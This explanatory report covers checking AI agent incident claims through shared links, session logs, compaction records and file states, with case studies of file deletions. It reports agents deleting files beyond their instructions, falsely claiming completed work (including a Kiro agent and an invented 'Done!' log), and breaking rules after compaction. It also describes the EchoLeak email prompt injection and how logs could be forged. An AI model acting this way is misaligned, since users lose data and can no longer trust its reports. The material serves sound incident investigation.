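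The person who posts a shared link may not be the person who had the conversation. ChatGPT links are anonymous by default, and Google does not add the user's name to the page or its address, so someone could find a stranger's link and present the incident as their own. A reader who doubts a ChatGPT post can ask the poster to add an agreed phrase to the conversation and update the original link, which someone who had only copied the link could not do. Passing this test shows that the poster controls the account, but not that the story is true.

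### Links that fail, mislead or expose too much

Gemini's public links expire after six months by default. Shaffer Shane and colleagues stopped collecting posts on March 12, 2026, so any Gemini link created during their study would normally have expired by mid-September. Anyone checking those cases after that would need saved copies. ChatGPT offers no expiry setting, but its links stop working if the user deletes the conversation or the account.

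Many business users can't share a link publicly. Links from ChatGPT's managed workspaces open only for eligible members of the same workspace, and everyone else sees an error message, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)*. OpenAI's two pages contradict each other on whether these links include later messages. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* rules out public links for Team and Enterprise customers, though an administrator can let members invite outsiders by email. According to Google's *Turn Conversation sharing on or off*, sharing is off by default for organisations, and existing links keep working if an administrator turns sharing on and later off again.

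These rules affect which incidents end up with a public link. An employee whose agent damages a company database may have only a screenshot to post, while a hobbyist with a personal account can publish the whole chat. A missing link is therefore very weak evidence that a business user's story is false.

A working link can also lead to the wrong site. Anyone can register an address that resembles a provider's and post any conversation there on a page in the same style. OpenAI advises users to check that a link is on its own domain. This check requires knowing which domains each provider uses, because Google's genuine Gemini links use a shortened domain instead of the Gemini site's address.

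A reader needs to check both that a link is on the provider's domain and that it is the type used for shared conversations. Anthropic's *Share session output as artifacts* explains that Claude Code can publish interactive web pages on Claude's own site, including at public links. A user could presumably have it build a page there that looks like a chat.

Sharing a real session can also expose private information. In July 2026, shared Claude chats appeared in Google's search results. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reported that some contained cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), Anthropic said that the chats become searchable only after someone posts the link where a search engine can see it. Posting a link on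 a public forum as evidence of an incident can therefore make the chat searchable.

Anthropic attaches a "noindex" instruction to each shared chat page to ask search engines to leave it out of their results. On July 27, Search Engine Journal found that a separate file, robots.txt, contained an instruction for crawlers not to open these pages. Google could therefore list a page whose address it had found elsewhere without seeing the noindex instruction. It was unclear whether the noindex instruction had been in place before that weekend.

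An agent session can hold more secrets than a chat, since the output of a single command may include a password or a customer's records. A user who notices this after posting has a good reason to withdraw the link. A user who fears that readers will spot a contradiction might also withdraw it, and readers can't tell from the dead link which reason applied.

### What an archive copy adds

An archive copy preserves a shared session after the original page disappears. Anthropic warns users that archive services may save shared chats and that turning off the link doesn't remove those copies. This is bad for privacy, but it helps anyone checking an incident.

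If an independent archive fetched the page itself, its copy is evidence that the address returned this text at a particular time. The poster can then no longer delete the conversation or replace it with a longer or shorter version unnoticed. Two copies made on different days can reveal an update. An archived copy is not evidence that the conversation was genuine, because an archive would copy a staged chat just as accurately.

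The archive needs to have fetched the page from the provider, because a poster can edit a copy saved to her own disk before uploading it elsewhere. Many pages load their text through scripts, so the archive may save the page layout without the messages, and an archive that obeys robots.txt may not open the page at all. Opening the archived copy, ideally on the day the link appears, shows whether the messages were saved.

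Readers can also preserve a shared ChatGPT or Gemini conversation by continuing it, which creates a separate copy in their own account. That copy survives if the original poster deletes the link. It is less useful to the public than an archive because it is private, and other people would have to trust the reader about where it came from. Claude's public pages are view-only, so readers can't copy a conversation this way.

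### Session identifiers

Posters sometimes publish a session identifier instead of a link, or leave one visible in a screenshot. The identifier is the string a provider uses to label a stored conversation. The example in Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* starts with `session_`, followed by letters and digits, and also appears in the session's web address.

An employee of the provider with the necessary access could use the identifier to look up the stored conversation and compare it with the poster's version, but an outsider could not. When someone uses the Claude Code command line to send a message to a session, the error "Session not found" means that the identifier doesn't match a session *that user can access*. Someone who tests an identifier from a screenshot could get this error whether the session is private or invented, so the error doesn't show whether the session exists.

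An outsider also cannot check the identifier against the text of the conversation. A forger can copy a real identifier from her own harmless session into a fake screenshot, and it will still look right even if she has changed every word of the conversation. OpenAI's older FAQ describes the string in a ChatGPT link as the conversation's ID, while its current guide lists a shared-link ID and a conversation ID as separate items in a user's data export. The string in a link may therefore differ from one in an exported file even when neither has been faked.

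Someone who publishes an identifier with a false story takes some risk, because the company could use that specific record to contradict her. The risk is small if the company won't discuss a customer's session, and it depends on how long the company keeps its records. A user can also delete the session. Anthropic says that deleting a Claude Code cloud session permanently removes the session and its data.

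## Exported session logs and full trajectories

Coding agents save a copy of the session to the user's disk, and the user can publish it. The provider also has a copy, but outsiders can't look it up.

### What coding agents write to disk

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both save sessions as JSONL, a text format in which each line is a separate record made up of named fields. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Session Transcripts*, lists the contents of a Codex file: every prompt, response, tool call, approval decision and token counter, with times. (Tokens are the words and word fragments in which a model reads and writes text.)

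Much of what is publicly known about Claude Code's log files comes from developers outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Session Management* gives a few example lines, but it doesn't publish the record format and changed it while Apache SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring project, was working with it, according to the project's *Claude Code Glossary*. A companion page, *Claude Code Adapter*, reports measurements of about 3,000 log files from one developer's machine. These measurements are the best available baseline for what a genuine log looks like, though other users' files may differ.

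The Codex names for calls and results in this table come from *Codex (OpenAI) Session Files Structure*, an independent description.

| Item | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | `uuid`, on most lines | None at the top level of a line |
| Link to the previous event | `parentUuid` | None at the top level; lines follow in order |
| Time | `timestamp` | `timestamp` |
| Role or kind of event | `type` | `type`, with a narrower type inside `payload` |
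| Tool call | `tool_use` | `function_call` |
| Tool result | `tool_result` | `function_call_output` |
| Model | `model`, on each response | The opening line names the model's provider |
| Token counts | `usage`, on each response | Token counters |
| Software version | `version` | `cli_version`, in the opening line |

In an example from December 2025, the first line of a Codex file also includes the project's instructions and the identifier of a Git commit, a saved version of the code. Anyone with access to the repository can look up that commit.

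Pearce explains in *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* that field names with underscores, such as `tool_use_id`, generally belong to the content that the model produces and receives, while names with internal capitals, such as `parentUuid`, are bookkeeping that Claude Code adds. This helps a reader separate what the model received from information that only the local software had. The naming doesn't show whether a log is authentic, because the local software writes both kinds of field to the file.

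### Five events from an invented log

The deletion of the `reports` folder might look like this in a Claude Code log. The example shortens the identifiers and times, leaves out most fields and nesting, and spreads each record over two lines.

```
{"type":"user", "uuid":"a1", "parentUuid":null, "timestamp":"10:02:11", "version":"2.1.270",
 "text":"Tidy the reports folder by moving its files into archive."}
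{"type":"assistant", "uuid":"b2", "parentUuid":"a1", "timestamp":"10:02:15", "model":"claude-opus-5", "output_tokens":74,
 "tool_use":{"id":"t1", "name":"Bash", "command":"cp reports/* archive/; rm -r reports"}}
{"type":"user", "uuid":"c3", "parentUuid":"b2", "timestamp":"10:02:16",
 "tool_result":{"tool_use_id":"t1", "is_error":false, "content":"cp: target 'archive/': No such file or directory"}}
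{"type":"assistant", "uuid":"d4", "parentUuid":"c3", "timestamp":"10:02:19", "model":"claude-opus-5", "output_tokens":16,
 "text":"Done! The reports folder is tidy."}
{"type":"user", "uuid":"e5", "parentUuid":"d4", "timestamp":"10:41:50",
 "text":"Where have my reports gone?"}
```

Event `a1` is the user's instruction, which is not an order to delete. Its parent is `null`, so it is the first event in this chain. The version number identifies the release of Claude Code that wrote the line.

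Event `b2` is the tool call, and its parent link connects it to the instruction. It contains the whole command, including the semicolon that made the accident possible, and the model's name, which few screenshots include. The token count measures how much text the model generated, and 74 is plausible for a short command. A count of several thousand would mean the model had generated far more than the line shows. The rest could be reasoning that the log leaves out, another part of the same response, or text that someone removed.

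Event `c3` has the type `user`, although nobody typed it. *Claude Code Transcript Format* explains that this type covers both typed messages and tool results, so a search for `user` lines will return many that no person wrote. The identifier `t1` pairs the result with its command. The content is the error from the failed copy, yet `is_error` is false because the last command on the line succeeded. A missing `is_error` field doesn't indicate success either, since Apache SkyWalking found the field on only 85.5% of tool results.

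The one-second gap between `b2` and `c3` can include waiting as well as the command's running time, which Claude Code doesn't record for most tools.

Event `d4` follows `c3` in the chain, so the model already had the copy error in its input when it wrote that the folder was tidy. A screenshot with the command's output collapsed could not show that. Event `e5` comes next, 39 minutes later, so according to the file the session ran no other command in that time. Another program could still have touched the folder without leaving a trace in the file.

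### What a supposedly full log can lack

The system prompt was missing from Claude Code's logs until recently. In one set of 44 sessions, Apache SkyWalking found no system prompt in any of the 56,505 records written by versions 2.1.220 to 2.1.252. From version 2.1.259 on, 42 of the 44 sessions contained a copy. The sessions all came from the VS Code extension, so the same may not hold for the command-line version. Even the newer logs don't preserve the complete input as the model received it. Users can have Claude Code save the body of every request and response to a separate folder, but only if they change a setting before the incident.

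Of 2,604 files with reasoning blocks, 2,603 contained no reasoning text, because Claude Code requests that the provider omit it. The exception was a run of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The other files' reasoning blocks contained only a signature, a string that Anthropic can verify but a reader can't interpret. A posted Claude Code log with pages of incriminating reasoning would therefore be unusual, and a reader should ask which model and version produced it.

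Sub-agents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, have their own files. On the measured machine, these files accounted for about 69% of the calls to the model. Roughly half the sessions had no sub-agents, so the main file can hold nearly all of a session or only a small part of it. If a sub-agent deleted the folder, a poster who uploads only the main file leaves out the command that deleted it.

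Claude Code usually stores a tool result from the main agent twice in the same record, once as the text for the model and once in a structured form for its own use. If the output is long, the text for the model may be cut. Among 516 results with very long output, Apache SkyWalking found that when this text had been cut, it was about 28 KB shorter than the structured copy. An error message in the missing part would be in the log, but the model might never have received it.

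When a user types while the agent is working, Claude Code can save the message as an attachment instead of an ordinary user message. About a third of everything people typed on the measured machine existed only as attachments. These messages are the most likely to contain an order to stop, so a tool that skips attachments when it turns the log into a readable conversation could make it look as if the user had never objected.

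Whole sessions disappear too. Of the 345 sessions in the machine's prompt history, 330 no longer had a log. Clean-up can also remove a session's main file but leave the sub-agent files, as Apache SkyWalking found in 12 of 41 session folders. A missing main file therefore doesn't mean the user hid it. If the user clears the conversation, Claude Code starts a new file with no pointer to the old one, so a poster can leave out the earlier file without creating a visible gap.

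Posters sometimes publish a readable version of a log in place of the original. Willison published one of his raw logs together with the output of a tool that converts such files to Markdown, a lightly formatted text, so anyone can compare the two. *FOLIO 001 · Kiro / Claude · documented misalignment*, a web page about Amazon's coding assistant Kiro, announces a "full 4,025-line verbatim transcript" in which the agent admits that it had claimed for weeks to have built software that didn't exist. But the page quotes only a few passages. It says that the file will be available once published, and a placeholder stands where the file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents) should be. Until the file appears, those quotations provide about as much evidence as a cropped screenshot.

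### Compaction

Summer Yue blamed compaction for the loss of her instruction. Compaction is necessary because a model accepts only a limited amount of input, called its context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that after compaction, the agent software sends the model a summary of the session history instead of the history itself.

Compaction does not shorten the log on disk in the same way. Vaughan (2026) points out in *PRO-LONG and the Lossless Memory Thesis* that Codex keeps the full history in its session file after compaction. Claude Code also keeps adding to its existing session file.

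Claude Code and Codex both mark where they compacted a conversation. Claude Code writes a `compact_boundary` record next to the summary, and Codex writes a `compacted` record. Claude Code's log also includes the summary, so a reader can compare it with the messages it replaced. Claude Code stores this summary as a `user` record with a flag marking it as a summary, so anyone who quotes the text without the flag may attribute to the user an instruction that the model wrote.

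Whether a rule survives compaction depends partly on where the user put it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. It summarizes folder-specific rules along with everything else, and reloads them in full only when it next touches a matching file.

Summaries can also change an instruction's meaning. In a case from *Slipstream* (2026), an agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave a second one alone. The summary contained an instruction to remove a function "from everywhere", so the agent removed it everywhere, and the code broke. Someone who saw only the end of that session would think the agent had ignored a clear limit.

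*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) looked for this kind of error systematically. Its experiments produced 44 failed runs, nine of them from a faulty scenario. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in a summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in earlier output, three contradicted it, and four were correct. Many runs repeated the same scenario, but the pattern remained when each combination of scenario and failure type was counted once (15 of 19). Because the analysis started from failures, these figures don't show how often compaction causes one.

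### Killed commands recorded as successes

Tamba's *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (July 2026) documents cases of a related fault in Claude Code. A command timed out, the compaction summary recorded its partial output as a confirmed result, and later sessions accepted the summary without checking it.

The fault begins when the system stops a long script with a termination signal (exit code 143) after the script has printed progress messages to the terminal but before it has saved its results. When Claude Code later compacts the session, the summary leaves out the exit code and presents the progress messages as proof that the work is finished. According to Tamba, the summary doesn't distinguish what appeared on the screen from what the program wrote to disk.

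In a blog post also called *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, Vaughan (2026) gives an example in which the summary lists two iterations, A1 and A2, as successful, but the output file contains no successful entries and eleven HTTP 400 errors, which mean the server rejected the requests as faulty. In the documented case, a false confirmation from a session running Claude Opus 4.7 carried over into a later session running Opus 4.6.

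Vaughan says the case reports cover four instances, all from one 48-hour workflow, and Tamba makes no claim about how common the fault is. Vaughan also warns Codex users about it, but he infers the risk from how compaction works and reports no case from Codex.

Four cases are enough to show that an agent can report work it never finished without inventing anything. If a user posts such a report as an example of the agent lying, the log can help explain it. The log should show the tool result with exit code 143, followed by the summary where the false claim first appears. A log that starts with the inherited summary would lack this evidence, and its reader would have no more reason to doubt the claim than the agent had.

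Vaughan also cites ConstraintRot, an experiment on safety rules that covered 1,323 episodes and seven families of models. Agents never broke a rule that was still in their full input, but after compaction they broke it 30% of the time. Repeating the rule separately after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero. Keeping the old history may help less than expected. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods on long tasks, including one that saved the earlier context to a file, and none consistently did better than an ordinary summary.

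### Catching a careless edit

The identifiers in a Claude Code file don't depend on what the lines contain, so someone with a text editor could change `ls reports`, which lists the folder's contents, to `rm -r reports`, which deletes the folder, without breaking the links between lines. Hashes of the lines' contents could expose the change, but the file doesn't include any.

A careless forger may still leave contradictions.

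- Broken links. Apache SkyWalking checked 60 main files and 2,851 sub-agent files, and every parent link pointed to a record that existed in the same file. If someone deleted event `c3` from the invented log, `d4` would have a parent that no longer exists.
- Unpaired calls. After the removal of duplicates, each of 103,503 tool calls had exactly one result. A later count found seven calls without one, each on the last line of a sub-agent's file. A call with no result in the middle of a main file would need an explanation.
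- Disagreement between copies. Someone who rewrites the text of a tool result may forget the structured copy in the same record.
- Impossible times. A result can't come before its command, and the first event in a Codex file shouldn't be hours away from the start time in the filename.
- Output that doesn't fit the command. The copy error in event `c3` uses the wording of the GNU version of `cp`, which is standard on Linux. If the file paths in the same log were those of a Mac, the user would have to have installed the GNU tools, or somebody wrote the error by hand.
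- Wrong version strings. On the measured machine, a copy of the system prompt first appeared in logs from version 2.1.259. One in a log labelled 2.1.240 would be suspicious.

Another check is whether a model wrote a given reply, since an alarming one may be a notice from the software. Claude Code sometimes adds its own `assistant` records and labels the model in them as synthetic. In Apache SkyWalking's files, the message identifiers of all 184,330 real responses began with `msg_`, and those of the 122 synthetic records did not.

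Genuine logs can fail simple versions of these checks. More than a quarter of the lines in the main files had no identifier, and 2.76% of the records with timestamps were out of order. 1,533 identifiers appeared twice because Claude Code sometimes rewrites a block of records just before compaction. In 314 of these pairs, the second copy was missing its command output, which could easily look like deliberate concealment. Compaction markers also have no ordinary parent link, so the chain of records appears to break there. One user resumed a session after 659 hours, and the version number changed partway through the file. Anomalies are rarely proof of tampering, but they are a reason to ask for the rest of the session's files.

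A careful forger can pass all of these checks. She can start with a real session, change only the text she needs to, update both copies of each result, and leave the identifiers alone. She can also run the checks before publishing, since they require only files she controls. She could even avoid editing the log by having the software feed the model a false tool result during the session. Passing every check therefore rules out little more than a clumsy forgery, although failing one can be strong evidence against a log.

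### Common formats for trajectories

Log formats differ between products, so developers have proposed shared ones. The most widely supported in the available documentation is the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF). Harbor is a software framework that runs agents, and its *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes the format as a way to store a complete history for debugging, display and training. Harbor can produce ATIF files from Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and other agents. The Go programming language project has a package for reading these files and presents ATIF as a solution to competing log formats.

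An ATIF file names the agent and its version, then lists numbered steps. Each step comes from the system, the user or the agent, and can hold a message, reasoning, tool calls, observations (ATIF's word for tool results), the model's name, a timestamp and token counts. Only the step's number, source and message are mandatory, according to *Struct Atif Step*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's own ATIF software. A file can therefore conform to the standard without timestamps or tool calls.

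Harbor also provides a validator, which checks that the steps are numbered in sequence from 1, that times have the right format, and that every observation refers to a tool call in the file. These checks can help detect a damaged file, but they don't test whether the recorded events happened. For example, Harbor's documentation shows how to build a sample trajectory by hand, in which an agent looks up Alphabet's share price, and then run it through the validator.

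Conversion can also lose evidence. NVIDIA's *Module atif* explains that its exporter skips the event marking the start of a tool's run and takes the tool call from the model's response instead. An investigator would know what the model requested but might have no separate record that the software began to carry it out.

Apache SkyWalking's *Session Data* is another shared format, which supports Claude Code, Kiro and the agent framework LangChain. It can hold the saved requests and responses as well as the session log. However, according to Apache SkyWalking, it drops the software version, working directory and Git branch when it converts an ordinary Claude Code message. A reader would need those fields for some of the consistency checks, and they are lost once Claude Code deletes the original.

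Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods on ten criteria. One criterion is whether a method records the agent's permissions. These can determine who was responsible for an incident, because a user who approved a deletion, for example, has a much weaker complaint about it. Codex logs include approval decisions, but NVIDIA's list of ATIF step fields has no dedicated field for them, only a general one for extra data. Wang and colleagues also caution that records with the same structure may not mean the same thing. An empty reasoning field, for instance, could mean that the model produced no reasoning, that the provider withheld it, or that the converter dropped it. A reader needs the original log as well as the converted one to tell these apart.

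## Reconstructing an incident from logs and file states

Even a genuine and complete log may not show what happened to the files. It contains the agent's commands and the text they returned, but a command's effect on the files depends on what was on the disk when it ran, and the returned text may not include that information. In two widely reported cases of lost files, the usual explanation depends on this missing information.

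### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025 the product manager Anuraag Gupta lost his files while trying out Gemini CLI. He filed a bug report on GitHub, a site where developers host and discuss code, and attached a text file with the "full powershell conversation" (PowerShell is a Windows command line). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to the file but calls it a "purported record". The label doesn't mean that Gupta edited the text, but it is reasonable because he could have, and the entry lists no second copy to compare it with.

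According to the entry, the agent tried and failed to create a folder, carried on as if the folder existed, and then overwrote all but one of the files with its move commands. When the Windows `move` command receives a single file and a destination that doesn't exist, it treats the destination as the file's new name. Moving `a.txt` into the missing folder `new` therefore produces a file called `new`, and a second command that moves `b.txt` to the same place can replace that file. After a series of such moves, only the last file is left, under the name meant for the folder.

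The shell and its options determine whether the second move replaces the earlier file, prompts for confirmation or fails. A single command that moves everything at once may also fail. The explanation therefore depends on the exact commands, and anyone with a Windows computer and a few dummy files can test it.

The agent gave a different account. Its closing messages survive in Frontpage's copy of a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". The word "likely" suggests that the agent saw no clear error message and inferred the failure from the missing files.

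If the transcript is genuine, the steps in the story still have unequal support:

| Step | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issued a command to create a folder | The command in the terminal | Shown |
| That command failed | The agent's later guess | Inferred |
| The agent took the folder to exist | The move commands that followed | Inferred from the order |
| The agent issued the move commands | The commands in the terminal | Shown |
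| The project folder was empty afterwards | The agent's closing message | Reported by the agent |
| The moves overwrote all but one file | How Windows treats a missing destination | Inferred |

The two accounts imply different file states. If the moves overwrote the files, one file should remain at the destination, with the intended folder's name. If the files went to an unknown location, they should all still exist somewhere. The agent could not check because its environment blocked searches outside the project directory. A listing of the destination would have shown which account was right. The database's figure of one surviving file fits the overwriting account, but only if somebody actually found that file.

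Some readers on Hacker News objected to relying on the agent's explanation, which has the same weaknesses as any other confession. One suggested feeding the model an invented history of actions and asking for its reasons, but gave no results. A commenter, gpm, replied that some products hide the model's input from the user, so the model may have more information than the user about what happened. He also said he had seen agents that could not detect whether a terminal command had failed, and others that received output too truncated to be useful. If something similar happened in Gupta's case, the model may have received no sign that the folder was missing.

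Other commenters described their own losses with Claude. One of them, gpm, wrote that Claude was supposed to remove one function from a file but deleted the whole file. Such anecdotes make Gupta's report more believable by showing that agents do this kind of thing, but they cannot prove that his transcript is authentic.

### 48,000 files and 614 junctions

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* gives the fullest account in English. The developer had assigned the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data, with instructions to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten went well, but the last required the agent to clear out and rebuild a test environment that contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but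 points to another folder on the same computer. These junctions pointed to the live files, so the clean-up followed them and deleted the originals.

The original Reddit post had been deleted by September 25, when TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* called it "now-deleted" and wrote that the agent "allegedly" deleted the files. The site's other article suggests the post may have been removed because Reddit users mocked the photo the poster had taken of the screen instead of a screenshot.

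Later coverage adds less support than its volume suggests, because all of these accounts trace back to one person's post. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* presents the cause as fact but names TechRadar as its only source. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* uses the conditional, as French journalists do for unconfirmed claims.

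The Czech report *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, from Centrum.cz, gives the most detailed explanation of the cause. It says that the agent wrote a Python script for the clean-up, with a guard against following symbolic links, another kind of pointer to a file or folder. Windows treats junctions separately, so the guard did not stop the script from entering them. Centrum.cz attributes its account of the script to the poster and cites "published logs" only for the duration. The junction explanation therefore rests on the poster's word, and the script itself is the record that could confirm it.

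Some of the reported details fit the explanation. The old test environment held 7,332 ordinary files, which together with the 48,218 live ones make up the reported total of 55,550. At that total, the deletion ran at about 540 files a second. An agent that issued a separate tool call for each file could not have worked that fast, because every call has to wait for the model. A script or a single recursive command must have deleted the files.

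The damage to the project's Git repository is more informative. According to Centrum.cz, the script deleted the directories `.git/objects`, `.git/refs` and `.git/logs` but left the index, Git's list of tracked files. The index is a file directly inside `.git`, beside those three folders. Deleting the whole project folder would normally have removed the index too, but a script that entered through junctions to individual subfolders could destroy the three folders without touching it. An interrupted deletion might leave a similar pattern, and the description again comes from the poster, but a forger seems unlikely to have got this detail right by accident.

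The surviving Git index listed 7,221 paths, so even an intact local repository could have restored the current versions of at most that many files. The rest of the 48,218 files may have been Git's own storage files or data the developer had never put under version control.

### Which records can test which causes

An investigator who knows the sequence of commands can still be unsure what kind of failure occurred. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors exist before anyone uses the agent, and include its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with too much access or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors (the term does not imply a human-like mind) are visible flaws in the agent's behavior, and the framework divides them into failures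 of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. In the framework, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which immediately precede the harm.

The framework then matches three sources of information (activity logs, system documentation and access, and facts about the tools) with the causes each can help to test. This table condenses the match:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
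|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log: user prompts and outside text | No | Yes | No |
| Activity log: scaffolding records | Yes | No | No |
| Activity log: reasoning, responses, actions, times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs, artifacts such as code | Yes | No | No |
| Model version, settings and access to the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool version, permissions, state and errors | No | Yes | No |

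Ezell and colleagues mark the version, settings and access as useful mainly for reconstructing an incident. Their "no" entries are stricter than an actual inquiry would be. User prompts, for example, do help identify errors of understanding when read together with the agent's response, because an investigator has to see the request to tell that the agent misread it.

The framework separates three explanations of Gupta's case that look identical in a terminal because they produce the same commands in the same order. The scaffolding may have discarded an error message before it reached the model, which would be a system factor. The shell may have returned nothing useful, which would be a contextual factor. Or the model may have received a clear error and moved the files anyway, which would be a failure of observation. To choose between them, an investigator needs the tool result as the model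 received it, including any error text and exit code.

In the 48,000-file case, the script could have destroyed the same files with or without a guard against symbolic links. A guard would suggest that the agent foresaw that a link might lead out of the test folder but was wrong about how Windows represents such links. If the script had no guard, that would suggest the agent's plan didn't take the danger into account.

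Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public advisories established that Copilot's safeguards had not filtered the email or blocked the output, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Logs and reasoning traces would help, although Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

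### A log that did not name the responsible call

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that searches for material and writes reports, produced a report containing false information. The analyst had the report, a description of how the user ran the program, the trajectory log and the full source code.

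The incident had three possible causes: a hallucination by the model, manipulated web pages, or a poisoned document in the user's knowledge base, a collection of files from which the program draws facts. The log listed the task, the research plan, the links visited and the requests to the model's provider. Cai and colleagues write that these traces ruled out the first two causes. They don't explain how, and the log lines they print show the status of a request to the model but not the model's reply, which seems weak evidence against a hallucination.

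The knowledge base was the remaining suspected source, so the analyst wanted to find the compromise entry point, the function call that first brought in the malicious content. A function is a named piece of a program, and a call is the place where the program runs it. Knowing the call would help the user find and remove the poisoned file from among hundreds, or show the developers where to add logging for next time. The analyst could not identify the call from the log, because the log recorded activities such as planning and searching, and many different function calls can carry out one such activity.

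The analyst then applied taint analysis, which traces where data from a given call can flow, to the source code. It found 1,895 calls that might have introduced untrusted content. The analyst used log messages to exclude parts of the program that had played no role, but this reduced the list only to 1,518. The line responsible was `loader.load()`. It doesn't mention a knowledge base, so an analyst has to infer what it loads by tracing where `loader` comes from and looking up what each possible version of it does. Cai and colleagues estimate that repeating this for every candidate would take hours.

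The tool Origin automatically links activity to code. Developers first label the functions that exchange data with outside sources or with the program's own memory and files. These labels covered between 2.4% and 8.9% of the functions in the five programs tested. Origin then spreads the labels along the paths data can take and sorts the functions into groups, such as those that receive input or retrieve stored knowledge. An analyst can then find which data flows from the knowledge base into the model's prompt, down to individual variables.

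An analyst using Origin narrowed each of eight attack incidents to a single entry point, which was correct every time. Five incidents took two queries each, and the other three took four. Queries about groups of functions left only 6% to 36% of the data-flow map to inspect. For comparison, Cai and colleagues gave three existing analysis programs the right answer in advance and tested only whether they could confirm the path from entry to harm. Two failed on all eight incidents, and the third partly succeeded on one.

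This result is strong, but it comes from a small set of incidents whose answers Cai and colleagues already knew. Their study with four participants tested only the labelling, and they report no trial in which independent analysts used Origin to solve an incident. Origin also requires the source code, which the reader of a post often lacks. It is meant for programs whose code fixes the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model chooses each step, and leave them to future research.

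An AI agent's logs normally record each command that the model issued, but not necessarily everything that the command did. If an agent writes a clean-up script and runs it, the log may contain a single tool call for 55,550 deletions. A reader would need the script's text and a record of what it did while running to learn which line let it delete files outside the test folder.

### More data and sufficient data

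Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey: "Detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence." Most logging methods they compare capture operations well, including inputs, outputs and times, but fewer preserve the agent's reasoning or permissions, or the connections between several agents working together. More tool results, for example, would not show whether the user had authorised a deletion.

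Software can try to fill such gaps afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe Watson, a method that reconstructs an agent's possible reasoning from its inputs and outputs. This reconstruction can suggest what to look for, but it is an inference, and a reader who finds it beside genuine log entries could easily mistake it for the agent's own output.

Another approach is to record events outside the agent. The survey's example is AgentSight, which observes a program's encrypted connections and its requests to the operating system. Such a record could list the individual deletions made by a script. It would contain less about the task behind them, so an investigator would have to match it with the agent's own log. Few of the methods in the survey combine the two.

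Methods for finding the decisive mistake in a long log also differ in what they look for. Cai and colleagues note that existing methods may identify a faulty state of the run, a faulty agent or a tool call, and these answers are not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues ask that any such claim come with a reference criterion and a way to validate it. One workable criterion is to choose the earliest action for which a sensible alternative would have prevented the loss. In Gupta's case, the failure to create a folder would not qualify, since folders sometimes can't be created. The first move command would, because the agent issued it without checking that the destination existed. For the 48,000 files, it is less clear whether the decisive mistake was writing the script or running it without first testing it on dummy folders.

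### What file states add

The most direct way to find out what happened to files is to compare lists from before and after the incident that give each file's location and a hash of its contents. If the location and hash are the same, the file is untouched. If the hash appears at a new location, the file was moved or renamed. If the location is the same but the hash is different, the contents were changed or overwritten. If the hash appears nowhere in the later list, the file is probably gone.

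In the earlier example of the `reports` folder, such a comparison would show that the files were missing everywhere and that neither list had an `archive` folder, which would rule out a move. It would also show, without any help from the agent, whether Gupta's files were overwritten or moved. Neither comparison would identify who or what caused the change, so the investigator has to match the change with the times in a log.

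Few users list their files just before an incident, so investigators usually have to reconstruct the earlier state from records kept for another reason. For code, the most common source is version history. In the Hacker News thread, gpm quoted a session in which Claude deleted a file called `main.rs`, wrote "Oops! I made a mistake", and restored it with an undo command. The recovery worked because gpm had instructed the agent to commit its work after every terminal command. With commits that frequent, an investigator can compare the tracked files at each step and see which command changed what. Most users commit far less often, so the comparison covers all changes since the last commit, including the user's own edits.

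Version history covers only the files that someone chose to track, and it may be lost along with them. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) describes this problem in the 48,000-file case, where one operation damaged both the working files and the data needed to rebuild their history. Both were stored in the same environment, and a copy on another machine would have survived.

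Snapshots preserve a whole disk or folder as it was at one point in time, whether or not anyone tracked the files. Windows can make them with a feature called Shadow Copy, which Reddit users suggested to the developer as a way to recover the files. A commenter on Gupta's case proposed a log-structured file system, which writes new data alongside the old instead of replacing it. Snapshots also narrow down when a file was lost. If a file is in the 10:00 snapshot but not the 10:15 one, it disappeared between those times. If an agent's log shows no relevant command in that period, either the log is incomplete or that agent did not remove the file.

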